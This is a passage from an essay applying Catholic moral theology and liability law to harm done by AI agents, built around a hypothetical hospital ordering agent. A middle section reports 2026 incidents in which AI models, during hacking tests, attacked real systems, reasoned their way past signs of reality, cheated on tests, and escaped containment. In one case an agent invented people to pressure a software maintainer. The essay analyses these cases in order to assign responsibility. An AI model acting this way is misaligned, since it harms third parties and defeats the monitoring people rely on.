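By the Church's own standard, then, some harms that AI causes are nobody's fault. The Vatican accepts in no. 3 of its Note that AI can produce solutions its programmers did not foresee, and presumably some of those will be harmful. So when it wants legal entities in no. 46 to remain accountable for the use of AI "and all its consequences", it must be distinguishing accountability from blame, as Leo XIV does. In no. 47 it also describes responsibility as care for others, not just accounting for results.

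Catholic thought has an old precedent for burdens that fall on people who have done nothing wrong. In medieval Church law, a judge who justly sentenced a man to death became "irregular", which barred him from ordination. Thomas Aquinas, in *Whether the consequences of the external action increase its goodness or malice?*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, explains that this resulted from the death itself and not from any fault. The parallel is loose, because irregularity gave the dead man's family nothing. But it shows that the tradition thought a person's involvement in a harm could still matter after they were found innocent.

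People are still at fault for many harms that no one foresaw. According to the Catechism (no. 1736), an action can be "indirectly voluntary" when it results from negligence about something a person should have known or done, as when a driver causes an accident because he never learned the traffic laws. Aquinas discusses this in more detail.

In the same article, Aquinas says that an unforeseen consequence makes an act better or worse if it follows from the nature of the act and does so in most cases, but not if it follows "by accident and seldom." He answers the objection that the Bible punishes people for consequences by discussing its example of an ox that kills someone. The owner is guilty if the ox was in the habit of goring, people had warned him and he had failed to shut it in. Aquinas comments that such a death follows from the nature of the cause and that the law supposes the owner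 foresaw it. The preceding verse in Exodus clears the owner of an ox with no such history.

In the article that follows *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, Aquinas also asks whether someone who kills by chance is guilty of murder. He answers that they are guilty if they were doing something unlawful or failed to take due care, and otherwise not. A related article, *Whether sin is aggravated by reason of its causing more harm?*, adds that a person engaged in an unlawful act is punishable even for accidental harm, because they neglected to consider what might happen. If the hospital's own rules forbade giving software the power to cancel orders and the chief pharmacist did it anyway, calling the shortage a freak result would be a weak excuse.

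### Ignorance that excuses and ignorance that doesn't

In *Of The Causes Of Sin, In Particular*, Aquinas holds that whether ignorance excuses people depends on what kind it is. People are obliged, he says, to know whatever their own duties require, but not such things as the theorems of geometry. Ignorance that no amount of study could have removed is "invincible" and is no sin. If a person could have removed their ignorance and had a duty to, it doesn't fully excuse them.

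He says that some people neglect to find things out because of "stress of work or other occupations". Their ignorance is indirectly voluntary, so it reduces their guilt without removing it. Others avoid knowledge so that they can do as they like, which seems to make the act worse. A chief pharmacist who never got round to reading the developer's list of known faults is in the first group, and one who told the staff not to forward it is in the second.

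Aquinas also requires that the ignorance made a difference to what the person did. He imagines a man who kills his father without recognising him, but who would have killed him anyway. The man acted *in* ignorance but not *through* it, so his ignorance is no excuse. The hospital's inquiry should therefore ask what the chief pharmacist would have done if someone had explained the danger. If the pharmacist would have run the agent anyway for the savings, it hardly matters that nobody explained it.

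He also holds that someone who neglects to learn something does wrong when they ought to be learning it, not for as long as they remain ignorant. In the hospital's case, the chief pharmacist did wrong when signing the authorisation without asking how the agent treated standing orders. This would be true even if the chief pharmacist was on holiday when the agent later cancelled one.

### How specific does foresight have to be?

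Whether Aquinas's distinction between usual and accidental consequences excuses people depends on which act is judged. On the figures used earlier, 12 of the agent's 12,000 actions are harmful, or one in a thousand, so harm is "seldom" and nearly everyone would seem to be excused. But on the Catholic view, those actions are not human acts. The human act was setting the agent to work for 90 days. If the filter and the purchasing officer together stop 72% of harmful actions, and each one has the same independent chance of being stopped, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.72¹², or 98%. Harm that follows a decision 98% of the time is not an accidental consequence of it. Denying that machines are moral agents therefore makes it harder for people to blame bad luck, because it leaves only their own decision to judge.

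The number of users matters too. Suppose the agent were much safer, and only one 90-day run in a hundred led to a shortage. A hospital that had a shortage could fairly call it an accident. But a developer with 500 such hospitals as customers should expect about five shortages every 90 days, so for the developer, shortages are a usual consequence of selling the product.

But almost any outcome can count as foreseeable or unforeseeable, depending on how broadly someone describes it. The table shows how quickly the figures fall as the description gets more detailed, assuming that the agent handles 300 drugs equally often and that one harmful action in ten involves a drug with no substitute.

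| What someone would have had to foresee | Chance over the 90 days |
|---|---|
| Some harmful action gets through | 98% |
| One involving a drug with no substitute gets through | 29% |
| One involving this particular drug gets through | 1.1% |
| One involving this drug gets through on a given day | 0.01% |

Matthias needs something like the last row for his argument, since he asks whether anyone could have predicted the machine's specific behaviour. The Catechism's example of a foreseeable and avoidable effect is a drunk driver who kills someone. Drunk drivers don't know whom they will hit or where, so the Catechism must only require foresight of a kind of harm. Thompson's rule for executives is similar, since they need only have foreseen mistakes of the same kind. However, the driver was already doing wrong by driving drunk, while a hospital that uses an agent is not doing wrong unless it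 does so carelessly.

Courts have long struggled to say when an unforeseen harm is of the same kind as a foreseeable one. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into a manhole that workmen had left unattended, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld his claim because burns from the lamp were foreseeable. Soon afterwards, in *Doughty v Turner*, a cover slipped into a vat of extremely hot liquid, and an unknown chemical reaction made the liquid erupt over a worker. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim because it considered the eruption different in kind from a splash, which was foreseeable.

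A workable test is whether the danger that people could foresee already called for the precaution that would have prevented the harm. The test fits the lamp better than the vat, but it suits AI agents well. The danger that "AI makes mistakes" is too general to be useful, because the only precaution it suggests is not using AI. The danger that "an agent that we have told to cut waste may cancel orders that patients depend on" is specific enough, because anyone who thinks of it will also think of removing the agent's power to cancel those orders.

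### The hospital's shortage in three versions

Suppose the developer's documentation warned that the agent sometimes cancels standing orders to save money, and the chief pharmacist was too busy to read it. The chief pharmacist had a duty to know about this risk, could easily have learned of it, and could have prevented the shortage by restricting the agent's login. The chief pharmacist's ignorance is therefore culpable, though the workload partly excuses it and whoever imposed that workload shares some of the responsibility.

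In a less clear-cut version, the documentation contained no warning, and nobody had tested the agent on a copy of the ordering system. Whether skipping the test was negligent depends on what it would have shown. If the agent cancels such an order in 60 of 100 attempts, an afternoon of testing would have revealed the problem. If it does so once in 5,000 attempts, even a careful hospital would probably have missed it, and the developer, which can run far more tests, is the better candidate for blame.

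Now suppose the hospital did everything right. It tested the agent, barred it from cancelling orders for drugs on a list of critical medicines, and reviewed the list every month. The drug that ran out was not on the list because it had a good substitute. Three days after the agent cancelled the order, the only manufacturer of the substitute withdrew it because of contamination. Nobody at the hospital or the developer could reasonably have foreseen this, so according to both the Catechism and Matthias, no one is to blame.

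In this last version, the hospital still owes it to the patients to explain what happened, arrange their treatment and add drugs with a single alternative supplier to the list. It can do all this without anyone pretending to be guilty. If it doesn't revise the list and the same thing happens in spring, it can't call the second shortage unforeseeable.

Negligence, culpable ignorance and the duty to answer therefore cover most of the cases in which Matthias thought no one was responsible. They can't satisfy a patient who wants somebody to be guilty when nobody is. Danaher called this a "retribution gap" in an earlier paper, *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), and warned that people might look for scapegoats. The Catholic account rightly leaves that gap open, since the purchasing officer would be the most convenient scapegoat.

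The case is harder when the hospital foresees the harm and accepts it. Suppose its staff used to make five harmful ordering mistakes every 90 days, while the agent makes 12, of which an average of 3.4 reach patients. Switching to the agent then spares some patients, but the hospital knows that others will be harmed. Under no. 1737, a person may tolerate a bad effect without willing it, as a mother accepts exhaustion when she looks after a sick child. Foreseeability is therefore necessary for blame but not sufficient.

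The comparison with human staff justifies using an agent, but not every power the hospital gave it. If the agent could have saved nearly as much without the power to cancel standing orders, the hospital exposed patients to that part of the risk for almost no benefit. It also matters that the mother bears the exhaustion herself, while someone else accepted the risk for the hospital's patients.

### Set-up errors and unexpected conduct

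Several incidents in 2026 combined human mistakes with AI behaviour that the people in charge had not expected. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find hidden data in a fictional scenario. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did because someone had misconfigured the test environment.

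The configuration error was an ordinary human mistake. An outside partner built all four exercises, and TechSpot reports a misunderstanding between the partner and Anthropic. The instructions also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, as is standard in such tests, so preventing harm relied heavily on the isolation, which nobody had properly checked. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

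The models' conduct is harder to judge. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that assessment in September, after concluding that the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, which it calls biased reasoning, and pursued their tasks even when this could cause harm. In the most serious case, researchers re-ran the model, Claude Mythos 5, from various points in the record with stronger hints that its surroundings were real. It mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An older model, Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

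Anthropic's account suggests that the incidents were partly foreseeable. Its tests before release had not revealed misconduct this severe, and it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. But it had described milder forms of both problems in the reports it publishes with its models. In one business test, for example, a Claude model had found reasons to join in price-fixing after calling it unethical. Anthropic does not regard the incidents as a new kind of failure. Under the precaution test, it had not foreseen how badly a model might behave, but it knew enough to ensure that a model with its safeguards off could not reach the internet.

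In a different sort of incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times on seven models in July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it gave the models internet access on purpose so that they could download tools, and in 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, so that model exceeded its task in about a fifth of its runs. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

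People also made errors here. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it concedes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. But these errors don't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

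AISI writes that it did not anticipate behaviour of this extent and severity, but it had found in an earlier analysis that every model it examined tried to cheat on hacking tests at least some of the time. One attempt could have succeeded if the institute's systems had been less secure. Cheating on a test is very different from deceiving a stranger, so AISI could not have foreseen this specific behaviour, even though it had already measured a general tendency to cheat. Whether the behaviour is described narrowly or broadly, somebody needed to watch the agents while they worked.

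Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes a similar point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. He objects to lumping the summer's incidents together, since OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, while Anthropic's tests were connected to the internet by accident and AISI's on purpose. But in his view, nobody was monitoring any of them. In the same article, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn calls AISI's experiment reasonable practice but agrees that it should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start. That seems fair for a test meant to discover what nobody yet knew.

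### Does one incident make the next one foreseeable?

Exodus treats the owner of an ox that gores someone to death more harshly if people had already warned him that the ox was dangerous. AI incidents raise the question of whether a warning about one person's agent also counts as a warning to the owners of other agents.

An incident involving one copy of a model nearly amounts to a warning about every other copy. Unlike oxen, which differ in temperament, all copies of a model start out the same, and differences in their behaviour come from their instructions, tools and situation. Anyone who ran Mythos 5 without safeguards and with open internet access after the summer of 2026 had therefore been warned about their own system. The warning is weaker for newer models but still applies. When Anthropic recreated part of its most serious incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful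 action about 80% of the time, and two newer models behaved in similar ways about 30% of the time. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that this would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, so it would not be safe to rely on switching suppliers.

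A warning also has to reach people in time. AISI's incident ended on 28 July, two days before Anthropic published its first three cases, so those cases could not have served as a warning. One of Anthropic's incidents dates from January 2026 and involved an older model than the others, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, although the evidence had been in its records for seven months. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant set. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged.

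A company that runs hacking tests with the safeguards off can be expected to check promptly whether they stayed inside the test environment. It would not be negligent to leave 481 million transcripts unread, but these tests are a small and obviously dangerous part of that total. On Aquinas's view, ignorance of what is in one's own records is rarely invincible, meaning that reasonable effort could usually overcome it.

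The hospital's position is different again, because its agent orders medicines with its normal safeguards in place and has no instructions to break into anything. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents don't make a cancelled drug order foreseeable, but they show that an agent may interpret the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, so it is unwise to rely on the agent to judge whether a limit applies. A chief pharmacist who wrote "never cancel critical orders" in the instructions but did not have the ordering system enforce it has a weaker excuse at the end of 2026 than at the beginning.

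This reasoning would go too far if it treated every published incident as a warning to everyone. Almost all harm would then count as foreseeable, and even pharmacists would have to keep up with technical reports. Aquinas's limit helps here because it requires people to know only what their own duties demand. Developers and testing bodies must follow such reports closely. A hospital can normally rely on its developer to pass on whatever affects the product, and if the developer doesn't, most of the blame for the hospital's ignorance shifts to the developer.

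Blame also risks punishing candour. Nearly all the evidence against Anthropic and AISI comes from their own publications, and an organisation that had looked less hard or kept quiet would appear more innocent. It would make sense to blame organisations for the precautions they neglected and credit them for disclosure, which is part of answering for a harm. The same applies to the hospital. If it doesn't disclose its shortage, another hospital may give the same agent the same power to cancel orders without knowing the danger. The second hospital's patients would then have a complaint against both hospitals.

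## Making someone answer and repair the harm

When a hospital postpones a patient's treatment because of the shortage, the patient is harmed even if nobody was at fault. Courts dealt with harms of this kind long before AI, and the law has several ways to make someone pay when blame is uncertain or absent.

### Four routes to compensation

Negligence, the most familiar route, requires fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the state's general rule as making people responsible for injuries they cause through a "want of ordinary care or skill". A patient would have to show that someone at the hospital or the developer had been careless and that this led to the injury.

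In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand suggested a rough test for carelessness. Skipping a precaution is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose that removing the agent's power to cancel orders would have cost the hospital $2,000 in expired stock over the 90 days. On the earlier figures, there was a 29% chance that a harmful action involving a drug with no substitute would get through. If all such actions were cancellations and one would do $50,000 of harm to patients, the expected harm was $14,500, so leaving the agent that power was careless under this test. But if the hospital took every sensible precaution and a contaminated substitute still caused the shortage, the patient can't recover damages for negligence.

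Employers are liable for careless employees, which is why the bakery had to pay for its driver. The hospital would also have to pay if its purchasing officer carelessly closed a clear alert. But this rule applies only when an employee has committed a legal wrong, and an agent cannot commit one because it is not a person in law. The hospital would have been liable if a clerk had carelessly cancelled the order, so it might owe less for the same mistake if it replaced the clerk with an agent. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission proposed closing this loophole by making organisations liable for an autonomous system wherever they would be liable for a human helper. The group would judge the system by the standard for people until such systems outperform people, and then by comparison with other available systems.

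Under product liability, the patient has to show that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused an injury, but not that the developer was careless. An agent that often cancels orders for irreplaceable medicines is probably defective, but one that does so once in 5,000 attempts might not be. In that case, the patient could lose even though the agent's mistake caused the injury.

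Under strict liability, whoever carries out certain activities pays for the harm they cause, however careful they were. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI fits an existing category in American law, that of "ultrahazardous" activities such as blasting with explosives. That label fits a hacking test with the safeguards off much better than it fits an agent that orders medicines.

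Applying strict liability only to AI could also discourage organizations from switching to safer agents. Suppose a hospital's staff cause five injuries a year, two of them through carelessness, while an agent would cause three. The hospital would pay only for the two careless injuries if it kept the staff, but for all three if it switched to the agent. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies to take safety seriously*, adds that strict liability might curtail open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that must pay for every customer's mistakes might well prefer to run the pharmacy service itself.

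| Route | What the patient must prove | Who pays | If everyone was careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness, injury and a causal link | Whoever was careless | Nobody |
| Employer's liability | An employee's wrong at work, injury and a causal link | The hospital | Nobody, unless the law treats the agent like an employee |
| Product liability | A defect, injury and a causal link | The developer | The developer, if the agent was defective |
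| Strict liability | Injury and a causal link to the activity | Whoever runs the activity | The same person or company, but few laws would cover an agent like this one |

### The rules at the end of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic warned that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). California had already settled one small part of that question with Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban it introduced as "narrow but targeted".

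The bill added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. In California, this would apply to both the hospital and the developer. They could still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

In a negligence case, the defense that "nobody could have foreseen that the agent would do this" comes close to the argument that California banned, but it concerns what people could have known. The patient's lawyer can therefore respond by asking about the hospital's tests, the agent's login and the developer's list of known faults. The law creates no new right to sue, and a hospital that had taken proper care would still win.

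The European Union has changed its liability law more. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer and cannot use a contract term to escape liability to the victim. The firm that sold the hospital its agent therefore couldn't tell an injured patient to claim instead from the company that trained the underlying model.

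The directive covers physical injury, psychological harm and the destruction of personal data, but not purely financial losses, such as money a customer loses after giving an agent their bank login. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned customers in October that they would bear any such losses. A patient whose illness got worse during the five-day shortage could claim under the directive, but neither the hospital nor a patient who lost only the cost of a wasted journey could.

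Chambers' *Defective by design* notes that claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That would be hard for a patient with no access to the agent's logs. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a court can order the developer to disclose evidence once the patient has made a plausible case, and can presume the agent was defective if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the patient has shown to be likely.

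Courts also have to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The maker of Matthias's lift, which learned to leave an executive stranded, could not escape liability just because the lift had changed its own settings. The directive does exempt manufacturers from liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though countries can opt out of this exemption. If the agent cancels the order in 60 of 100 test runs, the exemption should not protect its developer, because testing could have revealed the defect even if nobody understands what happens inside a language model.

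The directive does little for a patient who wants to sue the hospital for setting the agent up carelessly. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have helped by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The patient would therefore have to rely on national law.

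In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was enough. The AI Act lets people complain to a regulator but gives them no right to compensation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants a new law that also covers testing and development. Product liability would not have applied to the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not put it on the market.

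### California's case against OpenAI

That attack led to the most important lawsuit so far about an agent's unexpected conduct. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the story of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and were unpredictable, but removed their safeguards and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only from Hugging Face.

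Bonta does not allege that OpenAI could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* emphasises that nobody instructed the agents to target that company and that they got past existing controls. Both accounts can be true. The precaution test depends on whether the known danger already called for better isolation and monitoring. A company that switches off the safeguards on a model built to find security holes would seem to need both.

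OpenAI's main public reply is that the state is singling it out. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, and that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That complaint may be fair, since Anthropic and others had incidents too. But if every lab knew of the problem, it was easier to foresee. Following common practice also isn't a complete defence in negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand's court held a tugboat company liable for not carrying working radios, although hardly any tug companies supplied them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

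California alleges unfair business practices, including misleading statements about safety, and public nuisance (interference with rights the public shares), rather than negligence. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of improperly obtained money and profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI has acknowledged as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total about $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted a separate violation for each person a misleading statement reached.

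Much of the dispute is about how fully OpenAI has explained the incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of them, and it answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent and has cooperated with Bonta's office. No court had ruled on any of this by early December.

Bonta's position on blame is close to the pope's. "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," he told reporters (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). He added that the people who create and operate the machines must accept responsibility. But the complaint names only the two organisations, not any of these people, and includes "DOES 1-100", a standard placeholder that lets the state add defendants once it knows who they are.

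### Should the agent itself be liable?

Some lawyers have proposed making the AI system itself a defendant. In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. It also asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and limited liability for manufacturers, owners and users who paid into the fund. Well over a hundred experts signed an open letter against electronic personhood in 2018. In 2020, the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

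The idea has some practical appeal. An injured patient could sue one defendant with its own fund, without having to work out whether the forecast, the login or the alert caused the injury. The hospital, the developer and the forecasting firm could argue afterwards about who should refill the fund.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a more ambitious argument about future AI systems that have goals of their own and enough power to threaten people. They argue that without law, people and such systems would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking first. If the systems had rights to make contracts, own property and sue, both sides would have a reason to keep the peace, because continued trade would be worth more than a single victory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trade is worth 3 a year to each side, while an attack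 brings the attacker 5 in the first year and 1 a year after that. Compared with trading, the attacker gains 2 in the first year but loses 2 in every later year.

Under that arrangement an AI system would also own something that a court could take away. The threat of losing it would change an agent's choices only if the agent cared about keeping it, and current agents mostly have no lasting preferences of that kind. DeBardeleben argues that penalties put no pressure on an agent, and distinguishes predicting a consequence from bearing it. The hospital's agent might predict that cancelling the order would empty its own account, and cancel it anyway because it was instructed to prioritise cutting waste. Salib and Goldstein may be right about the systems they imagine, but for today's agents a penalty works better on the organisation that decides what the agent may do.

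Companies have legal personality because lawmakers found it useful for them to own property, sign contracts and appear in court. But people can still be found behind a company, unlike the "faceless entity" in Leo XIV's warning, which Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* also quotes. A court can summon its directors and staff, its owners lose money when it does, and its directors' names are often on a public register. Plaintiffs can sometimes sue an individual as well as the company. In its own suit against OpenAI, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users, the Florida Attorney General wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the claims, which may not succeed.

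Some companies are almost as faceless as the pope fears, so his objection applies to them too. A shell company may have no money and one director in another country. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that existing American law would even allow software to control a limited liability company with no human members. Victims get their protection from the duties that the law attaches to legal personality. Lawmakers could attach similar duties to an AI system, for example by requiring a named human representative, a minimum fund and insurance. That would meet most of the objection, but it would also remove most of the reason for the proposal, since a company with an insurance policy can already provide all of this.

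Much depends on whether the AI system's liability would add to that of the people behind it or replace it. Suppose the agent has a fund of $1 million and the shortage does $3 million of harm. If the hospital and the developer remain liable, the patients can recover the other $2 million from them. If the agent is the only defendant, the patients lose that money, and the hospital has bought protection from lawsuits for $1 million. The 2017 resolution was closer to replacement, because it offered limited liability to those who paid into the fund. The pope's warning about hidden human responsibility is right if the AI system's liability replaces that of people.

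Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law against granting it in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024. The Idaho law also covers animals and "environmental elements", and Utah's list includes plants and bodies of water, so legislators seem to have been at least as concerned about rights for nature as about AI. These laws stop people from using AI personhood to hide who is responsible, but they don't help a patient find those people or stop anyone from running an agent through a shell company.

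### Paying without guilt

The Catholic Church treats making people pay for harm that was not their fault as a moral question as well as a legal one. Its theologians worked out an answer in the manuals they wrote, from about the seventeenth century to the mid-twentieth, to help priests hear confessions. Much of the content concerned restitution, the duty to make good an injustice. Manuals such as Thomas Slater's, from 1908, distinguish theological fault from merely juridical fault.

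Theological fault is sin, and someone who unjustly and knowingly causes damage must repair it as a matter of conscience, whether or not anyone sues. Juridical fault means falling short of the care that the law requires without sinning, as when a conscientious person has a momentary lapse. Someone with only juridical fault generally has no duty in conscience to pay for the damage until a court justly orders it.

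A chief pharmacist at the hospital who told staff not to forward the list of known faults would owe restitution immediately, even if the patients never learned what had happened. A chief pharmacist who carefully compiled the list of critical medicines but accidentally left one out would not have sinned, though a court might still order them to pay.

The manuals predate AI, but their reasoning extends naturally to strict liability. If a just law requires whoever runs an agent to pay for its harms, they have a duty to pay, and paying does not mean they did anything wrong. A Catholic can therefore accept both the Catechism's limits on blame and a law that assigns costs regardless of blame.

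On its own, though, the rule would let a blameless hospital wait until somebody sued, and most patients with small losses never would. But under the manuals, people can also take on a duty to compensate by contract or by accepting an office. When it first puts the agent to work, a hospital could promise to compensate patients for any harm the agent does. It would then owe them the money without a lawsuit.

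When several people commit a wrong together and each is bound to repair the whole damage, the manuals generally make the person who ordered it pay first, followed by the person who carried it out and then the others who helped. People who stayed silent despite a duty to speak come last. If one cannot pay, the duty passes to the next. Modern courts do something similar with joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover everything from any one of several defendants and leaves the defendants to divide the cost among themselves. An AI agent owes no restitution, so if it carried out the wrong, the people before and after it in the order have to cover the whole amount.

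### Insurance and defendants who cannot pay

A duty to pay doesn't help a patient if the defendant has no money. Every court judgment has this weakness, and so do liability firebreaks, the contracts under which one company assumes liability for the agents further down a chain.

Insurance is the usual solution, and it suits harms that are rare for each customer but predictable overall. The developer with 500 hospitals as customers should expect about five shortages every 90 days. If each costs $200,000, the total is $1 million, or $2,000 per hospital, which the developer can add to its price. Nobody has to predict which hospitals will be affected, so the unpredictability of individual actions matters much less to an insurer than to someone trying to assign blame.

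The calculation assumes that the shortages are independent. But all 500 hospitals run the same agent, and a faulty update could make it cancel orders at all of them in the same week. The bill would then be $100 million, or 25 years of premiums. Some insurers are already wary. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover, so a hospital's ordinary policy may not cover the agent.

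A company that can't pay for a disaster also has too little reason to prevent one. Suppose a developer with $5 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million in harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $50,000 a year. It would refuse to spend $200,000 a year on a precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution would prevent five times that amount in expected harm.

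If developers had to carry insurance, as drivers in most countries already do, they would pay something closer to the true cost of the risks they create. An insurer could insist on good logs, or charge less if the agent cannot cancel orders. When nobody can find the owner of an agent that caused harm, governments would need a compensation fund, like the ones many countries already have for people injured by uninsured drivers.

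No insurer could cover the worst disasters. Gabriel Weil therefore suggests in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should award punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm but could easily have done far more. The amount would reflect the harm the company risked and could never have paid for. The attack on Hugging Face would be an obvious candidate, since Xinhua reports that the agents accessed only five customer datasets. But a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen, and experts' estimates might differ by a factor of a thousand.

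### When payment replaces explanation

A patient who receives full compensation may still never find out why the drug ran out, even if everyone involved acts reasonably. Most claims end in a settlement, often with a promise of confidentiality. The insurer wants to close the file, and the hospital's lawyers may advise the chief pharmacist to say nothing that could sound like an admission.

Many injured patients want more than money. Vincent, Young and Phillips (1994), in *Why Do People Sue Doctors?*, surveyed 227 patients and relatives who were taking legal action in England. Besides compensation, they wanted an explanation, wanted someone to be accountable, and wanted to stop the same thing from happening to others. A settlement that keeps the cause secret gives them only compensation, and other hospitals using the same AI agent can't learn from what went wrong.

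Making compensation depend on proof of fault does not ensure that victims get an explanation, because people who may lose a lawsuit have reason to keep quiet. Since 1974, a public scheme in New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries regardless of who was at fault, and in return people have mostly given up the right to sue for those injuries. Under that scheme alone, injured people could be paid without anyone having to explain what happened. But patients can also complain to a Health and Disability Commissioner, who can investigate and publish findings about their care.

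England has gone further in making hospitals explain themselves, imposing a statutory duty of candour on them in 2014. After a serious safety incident, they must tell the patient in person what they know, apologise, explain what further inquiries they will make and follow up in writing. The duty applies whether or not anyone was at fault, and an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence under English law. California keeps expressions of sympathy for an accident victim out of evidence, but not statements of fault. A Californian hospital could therefore safely tell a patient that it was sorry about the delay, but would take a legal risk by explaining that it had let the agent cancel any order.

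The English duty is close to what Leo XIV asks of those who use AI, although it belongs to the hospital and not to a particular person. Someone still has to meet with the patient. If that person is a press officer who knows only that "the system made an error", the hospital may have technically met its duty, but the patient should be able to ask for the chief pharmacist.
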